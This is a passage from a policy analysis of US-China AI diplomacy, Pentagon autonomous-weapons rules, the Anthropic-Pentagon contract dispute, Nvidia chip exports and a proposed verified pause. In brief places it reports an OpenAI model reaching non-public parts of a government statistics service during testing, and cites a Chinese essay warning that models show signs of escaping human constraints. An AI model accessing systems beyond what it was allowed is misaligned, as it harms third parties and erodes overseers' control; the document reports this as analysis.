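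Biden and Xi had agreed in California in November 2023 to start official talks on AI. Their officials met in Geneva in May 2024 and issued no joint text. That month an American official publicly urged China and Russia to match the promise on nuclear decisions that the United States, Britain and France had made in 2022. Washington had therefore been promoting the sentence on nuclear decisions before the two sides agreed to it. The words about prudence and responsibility were closer to Beijing's language, since a 2021 Chinese position paper had used nearly the same phrase.

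Before a leader decides whether to use nuclear weapons, satellites and radars look for missiles, software assesses whether an attack is under way, and staff prepare options. The leader may then have only minutes to choose one. The Lima statement covers only that choice. In September 1983 a Soviet satellite system reported American missiles that did not exist, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, told his superiors that it was a false alarm. A government could replace an officer like Petrov with software and still keep the Lima promise, provided that a person gave the final order. American policy was already stricter. In its 2022 nuclear review, the Pentagon promised to keep a person involved in every action critical to "informing and executing" the president's decision, which includes warning and advice.

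The statement has no provision for verification, and it is hard to imagine one, because transparency would endanger security more here than almost anywhere else. Inspectors would have to examine the systems that carry warnings and launch orders, and any flaw they found could help a rival disarm the country in a first strike.

Neither government gave up anything it is known to have wanted by promising to keep humans in control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. The United States had made the promise before, and there is no public evidence that China planned to let a machine launch its missiles. China lost some freedom to stay silent on the issue, and a Chinese officer who proposed an automatic launch system would now have to argue against Xi's words. Both governments have apparently kept the promise for two years, but outsiders could not detect a breach.

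### What the 2026 meetings produced

President Donald Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen in November, and they were due to meet again in Miami in mid-December. After the Beijing visit, Fudan University (2026) in Shanghai credited the leaders with moving AI into "a more pragmatic framework". *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, a DigiChina forum of specialists at Stanford University, was less sure what the new channels would achieve.

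US and Chinese officials held their first AI dialogue in September, during the eighth round of trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Days later Xi made a state visit to Washington, and both governments published lists of results. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) lists the dialogue and a channel for AI incidents seventh of eight. The White House wording, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), is almost identical but calls the technology "super intelligence", the term Trump prefers.

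Anything beyond those lists depends on what one side has said:

| | American statements | Chinese statements |
|---|---|---|
| AI dialogue | White House list, September | Official list, September |
| Channel for AI incidents | White House list, September | Official list, September |
| Better crisis communication between the two militaries | Statement, September | Official list, with a memorandum to follow "as soon as possible" |
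| Sharing methods for testing models before release | Expectation in a speech, 10 November | None |
| Human involvement in major military action | Television interview, 20 November | None |

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads the American side, gave both the speech and the interview. Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026) summarises the speech, in which he said what he expected from the dialogue. In the interview, which followed the Shenzhen meeting, he described an agreement that the leaders had already reached.

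Bessent described that agreement in more than one way, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report. He said that people should "always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes, but also that no major operation should begin without human involvement. The first statement would rule out a drone that chooses its own targets. The second would allow a general to order an offensive and then leave thousands of drones to decide whom to attack. It would change nothing, because no government is known to let software start a major operation.

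China has not confirmed either version in its accounts of the meeting. In Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi says that the two countries should guard against the safety risks of AI and keep it under human control, but he does not mention armed forces. Xinhua's longer Chinese-language account adds only that Trump named superintelligence, after farm products and energy, as a field for closer cooperation. Beijing may have left out the military point just to keep the summary short. But *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that more than a week later neither side had explained how the understanding would work.

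The talks have not slowed the competition. In the week of the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department moved to tighten limits on China's access to advanced chips, and Bessent said that American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models.

### China's proposals

Premier Li Qiang presented a Global AI Governance Action Plan in Shanghai in July 2025, days after Trump's administration published its own plan, *Winning the Race*. The Chinese plan's 13 points mostly concern civilian matters such as data, energy use, technical standards, safety testing and help for poorer countries. It does not propose limiting computing power or banning any weapon. Li also proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization based in Shanghai. At the same conference a year later, China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries, mainly in the Global South, according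 to Asia Times (2026). Such arrangements could bring technology and training to countries without leading laboratories, and would give China influence over the rules those countries adopt.

In November 2026 an essay in Qiushi, the Communist Party's theory journal, on the practical challenges of governing AI went much further than the plan. It warned that leading models already showed signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called this the strongest language on the subject to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet.

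The essay matters because a government that fears losing control of its own systems has a reason for restraint that doesn't depend on trusting its rival. In security dilemma terms, it would prefer joint restraint even to winning. But the essay is not official policy, and Chinese leaders could share the fears it describes and still conclude that they must build the most powerful systems first. American officials have drawn that conclusion about their own country. Bessent said in September that "nothing else would matter" if China won the AI race (Gonzalez (2026), in *US ramps up China rhetoric ahead of upcoming meeting*).

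### Would an agreement bind only one side?

The fullest case against any deal comes from the National Institute for Public Policy, a hawkish research institute near Washington. In *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, Dodge and Hochberg (2026) start from Colin Gray's view that rivals with opposed aims cannot agree on meaningful limits. They give two reasons why China would want an agreement on AI anyway. American courts and officials would enforce a treaty against American companies, while the Communist Party would let Chinese companies ignore it. China is also behind in advanced models and chips, so it gains from anything that slows the United States.

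They think inspectors could not prevent the cheating. The same model can write a legal brief in the morning and help with a hacking campaign at noon, with "no inspectable change in inventory". They would rather deny China the chips, machine tools and skilled people it needs, and they cite estimates that such advantages have a half-life of five to ten years. (They disclose that Claude, an AI model made by Anthropic, largely wrote the part of the article that contains these passages.)

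The legal argument that a treaty would constrain the United States more than China has some force. An American company that broke a treaty would risk prosecution and leaks by its own staff, while a Chinese company with state backing might risk neither. But the United States can lawfully leave a treaty when it wants to, as it left the ABM Treaty while Russia was complying.

Whether a limit on AI training would let China catch up depends on the type of limit. If the best American model took 100 units of computing to train and the best Chinese model took 60, a freeze would hold both countries at those levels and preserve the American lead. A common ceiling of 100 would stop the American laboratory and let the Chinese one catch up without breaking any rule. Dodge and Hochberg therefore have a good objection to a common ceiling, but a freeze would help China catch up only if China cheated.

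Dodge and Hochberg's own remedy, denying chips to China, also requires some of the monitoring they call impossible. The United States would have to find out who owns the chips, who rents them through cloud services and where smugglers send them. Dodge and Hochberg admit that the controls leak badly today. If governments could track chips well enough to make the denial policy work, they would also have part of what they need to verify a limit on large training runs.

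China has not behaved as though it strongly wants arms control on AI. It signed neither the Seoul text nor the Spanish one, and its action plan contains no limits on the United States. So far Beijing has asked for influence over standards and institutions.

According to Asia Times, Chinese commentators said that Washington asked for the AI talks because it feared China was gaining the advantage. They also said that further controls would only push Chinese companies to become self-sufficient. Sceptics in each country see the other's interest in talks as a sign of weakness, which makes it harder for either government to propose anything first.

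### Talk but sign nothing

The R Street Institute, a free-market research group in Washington, supports talks but opposes formal limits. Its paper *AI Dialogue with China*, written before a Trump–Xi summit, recommends crisis channels, voluntary norms and efforts to reach a common view of AI-enabled military systems. The paper warns that such talks can gradually lead to binding commitments that only the honest party keeps, and cites two precedents.

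One example is the Washington naval treaty. R Street says Japan left in 1934 and began building without limits, leaving the other navies organised around rules their rival no longer recognised. The historical record weakens this example, because the limits ran until the end of 1936 and Congress had kept the US Navy below them anyway.

The Biological Weapons Convention is a better precedent. The Soviet Union signed it in 1972 and then built a huge secret programme, and the other parties had no inspectors to find it. Even here, the treaty required the United States to give up little, because President Richard Nixon had already renounced biological weapons in 1969. The harm was that other governments believed the Soviet Union had stopped. A false promise about AI could do the same harm, signed or not, so R Street's distinction between signed and unsigned commitments matters less than whether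 other parties can check them.

R Street also praises the Cold War hotline between Washington and Moscow for keeping adversaries in contact during crises, not for producing arms control treaties. But the two governments created the hotline in June 1963 by signing a memorandum that specified the cables, equipment and route. A channel needs that kind of detail to work in a crisis, so "sign nothing" is poor advice for the measure R Street favours.

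### Why an incident channel might help

In June 2026, during internal training and testing, an OpenAI model got into non-public parts of an Australian government statistics service. OpenAI reported no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records. Such a breach can happen without anyone intending an attack. If a model had done the same to a Chinese military network, Chinese officers would have had good reason to suspect espionage, and a quick explanation could have mattered a great deal.

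Knowing which country an AI model came from would not settle who was responsible for an attack that used it. In November 2025 the American company Anthropic disclosed that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used its Claude Code tool to carry out 80 to 90 per cent of a spying campaign against about 30 targets, roughly four of which the group breached. Investigators may need days to work out who was behind such an attack, and commanders who fear a wider one may not want to wait.

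A direct channel lets one government tell the other that an AI system is out of control, what it may do next and how to stop it. Neither side has to slow its research, and the channel needs much less inspection than a limit on weapons because the government with the problem chooses what to reveal. For these reasons even opponents of arms control can support it, as R Street does.

In 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to notify each other immediately of any accidental or unexplained incident that might involve a nuclear detonation and could create a risk of nuclear war, so officers knew roughly what they had to report. By contrast, as of 17 November 2026 neither Washington nor Beijing had said publicly who would staff the AI channel, which incidents would count or what should happen after a warning, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert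 Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). The article cites Christopher LaRoche, writing in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, who feared that without shared criteria one side could still mistake a technical failure for an attack.

A government may also refuse to answer. After an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon off South Carolina in February 2023, the Pentagon asked for a call between the two defence ministers, and China declined. China has often cut off military contact when relations are bad, which is when the United States most wants it. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) argue in *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking* for establishing regular contact before a crisis. Officials who have exchanged routine messages for a year are more likely to recognise an urgent one, though a leader can still order them not to reply.

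A state could also lie, using the channel to call a deliberate cyberattack an accident. The recipient would have little reason to believe the message unless it contained something to check, such as records of what the model did or a way to block it. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, whom EconoTimes also cites, suggests starting with limited technical exchanges that reveal nothing sensitive. Those would be safe, but a warning about a real failure might have to reveal much more.

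### Trade officials in charge

Neither country's armed forces lead the AI dialogue. Treasury Secretary Bessent leads the American side, and China's commerce ministry announced the first session as part of the trade talks. Xinhua's Chinese-language account of the Shenzhen meeting lists the foreign minister and the vice-premier responsible for trade among those present, but no serving military officer. The memorandum on military crisis communication is a separate matter for the two militaries, and neither of Xinhua's accounts of the meeting mentions it.

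R Street objected to this arrangement before the dialogue began, arguing that the Treasury should not set technical norms for AI safety and might accept commitments because they would look good at a summit. The results so far suggest the opposite problem, since these officials have promised very little. They are also poorly placed to promise more, because a finance minister cannot tell an army which decisions to leave to software. Their advantage is that they meet often, unlike the defence ministries.

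Trump has set the narrowest limit on what American negotiators can accept. In September he said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The announcement that month followed weeks of calls for stricter domestic rules from prominent people in technology and politics. That pressure may have made a dialogue more attractive, but the public accounts don't show that a company or campaign shaped its terms.

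The link to trade also makes the dialogue vulnerable. Wu (2026), in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*, reports that in September the two leaders extended their tariff truce by only two months. The Miami meeting was expected to decide what came next. If the truce collapses, the officials who would have to keep the AI dialogue going will also be fighting over tariffs.

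## The US defence department, AI companies and the limits Washington accepts

American diplomats have refused binding rules on autonomous weapons in Geneva and promised little in the AI talks with China. How far they can go depends largely on officials and companies at home. The Pentagon has its own policy on autonomous weapons, which it can change without asking any other country. In 2026 it punished the AI company Anthropic, which insisted on limits of its own. The chipmaker Nvidia has campaigned for years against limits on what it may sell to China.

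### Directive 3000.09

The Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons was the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2012). Its replacement, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), keeps the same basic structure. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* points out that the 2012 version did not ban autonomous weapons or require a "human in the loop", and neither does the new one. Weapons must allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and senior officials must approve some of them twice:

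| | Who must approve | What they check |
|---|---|---|
| Before formal development | Under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering; vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff | The design allows human judgement and keeps attacks within the intended time and area; test plans and a preliminary legal review exist |
| Before fielding | Under secretaries for policy and for acquisition; vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff | Realistic tests, trained operators, clear controls for switching functions off, a completed legal review |

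Whether a weapon needs this review depends mainly on who picks the target. A missile that homes in on a particular formation of tanks chosen by an operator is semi-autonomous and needs no senior approval. A drone that looks for any tank of a certain model is autonomous, because the operator has chosen a type of target rather than a specific group. Software such as Maven, which proposes targets for people to approve, does not trigger the review.

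The directive also exempts supervised guns that defend ships, bases and vehicles against incoming objects. It does not cover cyber weapons or mines. For other weapons, the deputy secretary of defence can waive the review "in cases of urgent military need". Human Rights Watch (2023) criticised the Pentagon for keeping such waivers. Congress has since required the Pentagon to report each waiver within 30 days, with the reasons and expected duration, according to AGORA, a database of AI laws.

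In 2019 a Pentagon spokesperson said that no weapon had yet been required to go through the review. Breaking Defense (2023) suggested this could mean either that nobody had proposed a weapon that met the criteria or that any such weapon had received a waiver. Developers may also have kept a person in control to avoid the review, in which case the requirement would have had a real effect but left no record of it. The Pentagon does not publish its reviews, so outsiders cannot tell how often it has held one since 2019.

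The 2023 directive still appears to be in force. In July, Tan (2026) argued in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* that its definitions should be updated, not replaced. Human Rights Watch notes that the directive is valid for up to ten years, so it would lapse by January 2033.

### The "AI-first" strategy

Hegseth issued three memoranda on AI, data and innovation on 9 January 2026. The law firm Holland & Knight summarises them for contractors in *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026). The strategy memo (Department of War, 2026) orders the armed forces to become "AI-first". One of its seven leading projects, Agent Network, is to develop AI agents that help manage battles, from planning a campaign to carrying out attacks. Another, GenAI.mil, gives three million military and civilian staff access to commercial AI models. Annett and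 Giordano write in *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power* that Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, believes the department long used too little AI.

The memo changed several rules:

- The newest AI models should reach users within 30 days of their public release.
- An official who refuses the AI office's request for data must justify the refusal within seven days.
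- A monthly "Barrier Removal Board" may waive any requirement that is not set by law.
- By early July, all new contracts for AI services had to allow "any lawful use".

Defense One (2026) counted "responsible AI" and ethical considerations among the "blockers" that the strategy aimed to remove. Hegseth's own list of blockers includes testing and certification. He wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", but did not define alignment. AI researchers use the term to mean making a system do what people intend.

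The memo does not mention Directive 3000.09 but could weaken it. The directive's senior review is Pentagon policy, not law, so the new board might claim the power to waive it, although the directive gives that power to the deputy secretary. The memo's emphasis on speed is also a problem because a weapon whose algorithms change substantially needs two new approvals. A drone that received a new AI model every few months might need them repeatedly. The 30-day target is mainly for general-purpose models, most of which do office work or planning. If the Pentagon applies it to weapons too, officials will have to slow the updates, grant waivers or decide that most changes are minor.

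### Anthropic's two limits

US defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude since 2024. In July 2025 the Pentagon gave the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms allowed military users to analyse foreign intelligence and carry out offensive cyber operations, but prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. That autumn the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept those two prohibitions. The fullest account of what followed is in the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California.

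Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare and that AI made possible forms of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. He offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. Hegseth called the concerns "understandable" but said no supplier would have a veto over the department. Michael later said Anthropic's leaders had told him the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time if it wanted an exception.

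Michael's objection is reasonable if his account is right, since no army would want to phone a supplier in the middle of a battle. But "veto" overstates Anthropic's power, because the limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic could not see how the Pentagon used Claude and had no technical means of stopping a forbidden use. The limits were therefore also a weak safeguard, since a breach would probably have come to light only through a leak.

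On 24 February 2026 Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on the 27th to agree. Otherwise he would declare the company a risk to the military's supply chain, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to force it to provide Claude without restrictions. These threats contradict each other, because one treats the company as dangerous and the other as indispensable. Anthropic refused, and the government imposed three sanctions:

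| Sanction | Who it affected |
|---|---|
| Trump's order of 27 February to stop using Anthropic's technology | All federal agencies, with six months for some to phase it out |
| Hegseth's order of the same day to stop doing business with Anthropic | Every company that does business with the military, even on unrelated work |
| Formal designation as a supply-chain risk, 3 March | Suppliers of national security systems |

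Hegseth's designation used a 2010 law meant to stop adversaries from sabotaging military computers. The day after he signed the designation, Michael emailed Amodei a draft contract and wrote that they were "very close".

OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the sanctions. It published a clause that bars its models from independently directing autonomous weapons wherever law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control. But Directive 3000.09 does not require a person to approve each attack, so the clause may prohibit very little. Its main value is that, according to OpenAI, the rules as they stood in early 2026 will continue to apply under the agreement even if the Pentagon later relaxes them.

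### What the courts decided

Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two different laws. In California, Judge Rita Lin suspended the sanctions in March and ruled against the government on 27 August. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its public criticism, and had given the company no chance to respond beforehand. She also found that Hegseth had no authority to order contractors to boycott Anthropic. The Pentagon remained free to choose another supplier.

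In April the federal appeals court in Washington declined to suspend the designation under the other law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act. The judges weighed the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interference with military purchases during a war, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*. On 25 September the court upheld the designation two to one. Huamani (2026), in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, quotes Judge Gregory Katsas's view that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" Anthropic might design Claude to refuse some national security work.

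The rulings conflict less than they seem to. Lin relied on undisputed evidence that Anthropic cannot alter or switch off a model once the Pentagon has it, while Katsas was concerned about how the company might design a model before delivery. The Pentagon tests each new model, which should reduce that risk, but no test can cover every order a commander might give. Lin had the stronger evidence about the government's motive, since officials who truly feared sabotage would be unlikely to have kept negotiating with Anthropic. Agencies also went on to discuss, and in some cases use, the company's newer model, Mythos.

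For now, the Pentagon can remove Claude from its systems and keep it out of defence work, while Lin's ruling protects Anthropic from the wider bans. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the decision exposes companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would probably grant it.

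Retired military officers, employees of OpenAI and Google, and technology trade associations filed briefs supporting Anthropic, according to the docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. They did not necessarily support limits on weapons. A trade association, for example, has good reason to oppose a government that can ruin a supplier over a contract dispute, whatever the contract was about.

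### Nvidia and the chip rules

Since October 2022 the US Commerce Department has required licences to export the most powerful AI chips to China. It scores a chip by multiplying its peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each number it processes. The original rule covered chips that scored at least 4,800 and also had very fast links to other chips. Nvidia therefore sold versions with slower links in China. In October 2023 the department dropped the test for links and added lower thresholds. Nvidia then designed the H20, which scored 2,368, just below a threshold of 2,400. Navies had similarly designed cruisers to fit just within the Washington treaty's size limit.

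| | Decision | Effect on sales |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Licences for the most powerful chips | Tighter |
| October 2023 | Licences for most of the slowed-down versions too | Tighter |
| January 2025 | Biden's government plans caps on chip exports to most countries | Tighter |
| May 2025 | Trump's government drops the caps | Looser |
| April 2025 | Licences for the H20 | Tighter |
| July–August 2025 | H20 sales allowed in return for 15 per cent of the revenue | Looser |
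| December 2025 | Trump agrees to sales of the H200 in return for 25 per cent | Looser |
| November 2026 | The Commerce Department moves to tighten the limits again | Tighter |

The H200 scores about 15,800, more than six times as much as the H20 and more than three times the main threshold. Trump agreed to sell China a better chip than the ones Biden banned in 2022.

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, argues that the United States gains when the rest of the world builds AI on American technology. He repeated this in *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), adding that Americans should get the best chips first. Supporters of export controls reply that computing power is what Chinese AI companies lack most, and that a chip sold to a civilian company can also train military models. Both arguments could be correct, since a sale may slow the growth of Chinese chipmakers while helping Chinese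 AI developers. The second effect comes sooner, which matters if the next few years of AI development are decisive.

Huang met Trump shortly before the H20 decision in July 2025. The meeting may have influenced the decision, but American officials also linked it to a deal over Chinese rare earths, minerals that many American manufacturers need. Nvidia gained less than it hoped because the Chinese authorities discouraged companies from buying the H20.

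The lobbying is easier to see in Congress. In 2025 the Senate added the GAIN AI Act to its annual defence bill. The act would have made chipmakers serve American customers before selling advanced chips to China. Microsoft and Amazon, which buy huge numbers of chips, supported it, and Nvidia opposed it. Negotiators left it out of the final bill in December, around the time Trump announced the H200 decision. The White House had also opposed the act, so Nvidia may have won only because the president was on its side.

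### The December 2026 hearing

The Senate Banking Committee questioned Huang on 3 December 2026 about chips that had reached China illegally. Huang conceded that smugglers were getting computers with Nvidia chips into China (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). Senators were concerned that Chinese companies were buying chips through intermediaries in South-East Asia or renting computing power remotely.

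They asked about Nvidia's sales to Megaspeed, a Singapore company, and about Jensen Huang's undisclosed relationship with Alice Huang, a former Megaspeed executive. American intelligence officials reportedly suspect Alice Huang of links to Chinese intelligence. Jensen Huang denied ever giving her confidential information. He said he believed Nvidia had not sold restricted chips to any customer it thought was diverting them. His statement covers only what the company believed, so it could be true even if many of the chips ended up in China.

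Both parties were critical. The committee's Republican chairman, Tim Scott, said that the door to China "must be slammed shut". The senior Democrat, Elizabeth Warren, asked why the government had let Nvidia put its profits ahead of national security (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). The committee authorised a subpoena for Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick in case he did not agree to appear on 17 December.

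Huang had briefly left his job as chief executive in November. He told the senators that Trump had called him twice during that time, and that Vice President JD Vance had offered to have officials reassure Nvidia's board about his return (Mollman and Feldman, 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*). These contacts show remarkable access, but not what Huang asked for or whether Trump changed any rule as a result.

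### What the money can prove

Nvidia reported spending about $640,000 on lobbying in 2024, Anthropic $720,000 and OpenAI $1.76 million. All three spent more in 2025, when Nvidia's total rose several-fold. These are small sums for such companies. American companies must report how much they spend on lobbying, which issues they raise and which parts of government they contact, but not what position they took or which officials they met. The filings also don't include calls from a president to a chief executive.

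The filings can therefore show that a company was interested in a bill and when that interest began, but not that the company changed the outcome. The same was true of the shipbuilders' payments to William Shearer.

The Pentagon gave OpenAI, Google and xAI agreements with the same ceiling as Anthropic's, $200 million, which is the most it may spend on each agreement rather than the amount it has paid. Anthropic could refuse partly because its agreement was worth at most about $100 million a year. The company estimated that the sanctions, by contrast, could cost it several billion dollars in 2026. Hegseth's real leverage came from the threat to Anthropic's other customers, and Lin ruled that he had no right to use it.

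Some companies and campaigns lobby for limits. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a nonprofit, campaigned for the GAIN AI Act. Anthropic has long supported chip controls, and in April 2025 it described smugglers hiding chips in fake baby bumps and among live lobsters. Nvidia dismissed these accounts as "tall tales". In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a political group that favours AI regulation and export controls. Anthropic has a commercial interest in chip controls, because they hold back its Chinese competitors. It had much less to gain from its limits on autonomous weapons, and it lost a customer over them.

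Employees have also forced companies to accept limits. In 2018 thousands of Google staff protested against the company's work on Project Maven. Google let the contract lapse and promised not to build AI for weapons. Maven continued because other companies took over the work, and Google dropped its promise in February 2025.

### How far a state can control its experts

The Pentagon needs AI companies because they know more about AI than it does. The political scientists Johansen and Kruck (2025), in *The competence–control trade-off in military AI innovation*, argue that this leaves governments with a dilemma. A company that is free to innovate is more useful but harder to control, while strict control makes it less useful. They expect a government's choice to depend on how fast the technology is changing and how intense its rivalry with other states is:

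| | Moderate rivalry | Strong rivalry |
|---|---|---|
| Moderate technological change | State and companies develop expertise together | State builds its own expertise |
| Strong technological change | Voluntary codes and flexible contracts | Binding rules, monitoring and penalties |

According to one account of autonomous weapons, the United States has used all four approaches over the past few decades, starting with joint development and ending with binding rules. No approach lasts, because each leaves the government short of either expertise or control.

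The Anthropic dispute partly fits Johansen and Kruck's theory. Technology and rivalry were both intense in 2026, and the Pentagon resorted to contract rules and penalties. As the theory predicts, it also lost access to a model whose "exquisite capabilities" Hegseth had praised. But Johansen and Kruck reject explanations based on domestic politics, which fit this case better. They say a company can escape control by withholding effort or by letting technology spread to rivals. The Pentagon saw Anthropic as doing the first, and senators accused Nvidia of allowing the second. Trump punished Anthropic and repeatedly helped Nvidia. The technology and the rivalry were the same in both cases, so they cannot explain the difference. Huang's good relations with Trump and Amodei's public criticism may explain it.

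### Does bureaucracy slow the race?

Lawyers, testers and purchasing officials may restrain the United States more than any declaration does. Anthropic waited 18 months for the security clearance it needed for secret work. Hegseth has repeatedly tried to speed up the purchase of weapons that shoot down drones, which suggests that the delays are significant. *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits* (Vincent, 2026) quotes a spokesperson who rejected "a slow-moving bureaucracy". Five weeks later Hegseth reissued guidance on the same subject. *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026) describes it as an attempt to reform "historically lengthy approval processes".

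Slow procurement is a poor substitute for arms control. It delays defensive weapons as well as offensive ones, including counter-drone weapons, which mainly protect soldiers and bases. The United States has not promised China that the delays will continue, so China has no reason to slow down in return. Waiting for approval also does not make a weapon safer.

Legal reviews and tests can change a weapon's design. A reviewer who asks how a drone will stop at the edge of its search area may force the developers to add a limit. Many of these checks are Pentagon policy, so the Barrier Removal Board can waive them. Checks that Congress has written into law are better protected, so legislators can impose limits without a treaty. Such a law would need the president's signature or enough votes to override a veto, but it would not need the two-thirds Senate vote required for a treaty, or the bargains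 that went with ratifying the nuclear treaties.

### What the domestic limits achieved

| | Directive 3000.09 | Anthropic's terms | Chip controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| What did it stop? | No weapon that is publicly known | No use that is publicly known | Many legal sales of advanced chips |
| How long did it hold? | Since 2012, with one revision | From 2024 until the 2026 dispute | Since 2022, with repeated changes |
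| What happened in that time? | The Pentagon set out rules for testing and review | The Pentagon found other suppliers | Nvidia designed chips to fit the rules, and smugglers evaded them |
| Who shaped it? | Pentagon officials | Anthropic and Hegseth | Presidents, the Commerce Department, Congress and Nvidia |

Only the chip controls clearly stopped a powerful organisation from doing what it wanted, and they are aimed at a rival. Washington has been much more willing to limit China's computing power than to limit its own weapons. The controls would also be hard to use in a bargain with China, because Trump has already shown he will loosen them for a share of Nvidia's revenue.

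The directive has lasted longest, probably because it restricts the armed services least. Like the Political Declaration, which borrowed from it, it lets them build almost any weapon they can justify. Anthropic's terms were stricter, and the Pentagon rejected them even though it had no publicly known plan to use Claude in the ways they prohibited. This suggests that officials objected to having an outside limit as much as to its content. They would probably object even more strongly to a foreign limit.

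### China and Russia

Almost all of this evidence comes from court files, published directives, lobbying reports and public hearings. China and Russia produce few comparable records. Researchers know that the Chinese military buys AI from private companies, and the order to avoid the H20 shows that Beijing will overrule those companies. But if a Chinese company refused to let the army use its model in autonomous weapons, outsiders would probably never hear of it. Russia's arms industry is mostly state-owned, so disputes there are more likely to occur in private between ministries and state companies.

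Johansen and Kruck expect their dilemma to affect all advanced democratic military powers, so whether it also affects China and Russia remains an open question. Chinese companies may not always obey the government, and Chinese generals may also face lawyers, auditors or slow purchasing offices. American officials who cite an unrestrained rival as a reason to remove their own limits are relying on a claim that nobody outside Beijing can check.

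## A proposed verified pause and how long it could hold

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, published Plan A, a proposal for the United States and China to slow AI development together and inspect each other's data centres. Neither government has adopted it, and their talks have produced only a dialogue and a promised channel for reporting incidents. But the plan is specific enough to test. In November the economist Li Gan calculated in *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) how long such an agreement could last before cheating or leaving became the better choice.

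### What Plan A would require

The plan has six authors, including Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). It is written as a story about the years to 2040, which the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* describes as a recommendation, not a prediction. In the story, the two governments make a deal in 2029 and let AI improve slowly until it matches the best human experts in 2035. They then pause for five years and resume in 2040. Without a deal, superintelligence (AI far more capable than any person) would arrive in 2030.

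Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, a blog post by a contributor to the plan, explains how the two governments would take control of the chips. Few companies design advanced AI chips and few factories make them, so the governments could order both to supply only licensed customers. Inspectors would look for existing chips in large data centres, which are hard to hide, and trace the rest through sales records. The project expects them to find 98.5 per cent of existing chips. These would go to licensed data centres that the other country's inspectors could audit. Companies would keep training models there, under a ceiling on capability that both governments would raise at the same time.

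Inspectors might struggle to know how much computing power a country should be declaring. The Star's *China’s dark compute power could be 6,000 times higher than current estimates* (2026) reports that China's official figure for its AI computing power is more than 6,000 times the total for Chinese machines on the Top500, a public list of supercomputers. Little of that gap is evidence of concealment, because owners choose whether to enter the list and most AI data centres never appear on it. But inspectors would have no good public figure to check a Chinese declaration against.

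Companies would also have to publish how they train their models, though their customers' conversations would stay private. In 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Kokotajlo argues that publishing training methods would speed up safety research, expose dangerous practices and let companies in other countries catch up.

Plan A treats going too slowly as a risk as well as going too fast, partly because agreements tend to collapse within a few decades. A government could also use the missing 1.5 per cent of chips to train a dangerous military AI, though the project thinks this would take more than ten years. Better chips and algorithms would eventually let a small laboratory do what now takes a data centre the size of a town. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025)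 proposes a stricter halt with no restart date, which would last until development no longer posed catastrophic risks. Plan A would also let the pause continue past 2040 if researchers had not learned to make AI safe, so the two proposals differ less than they seem to.

### What a limit on frontier AI would mean for armed forces

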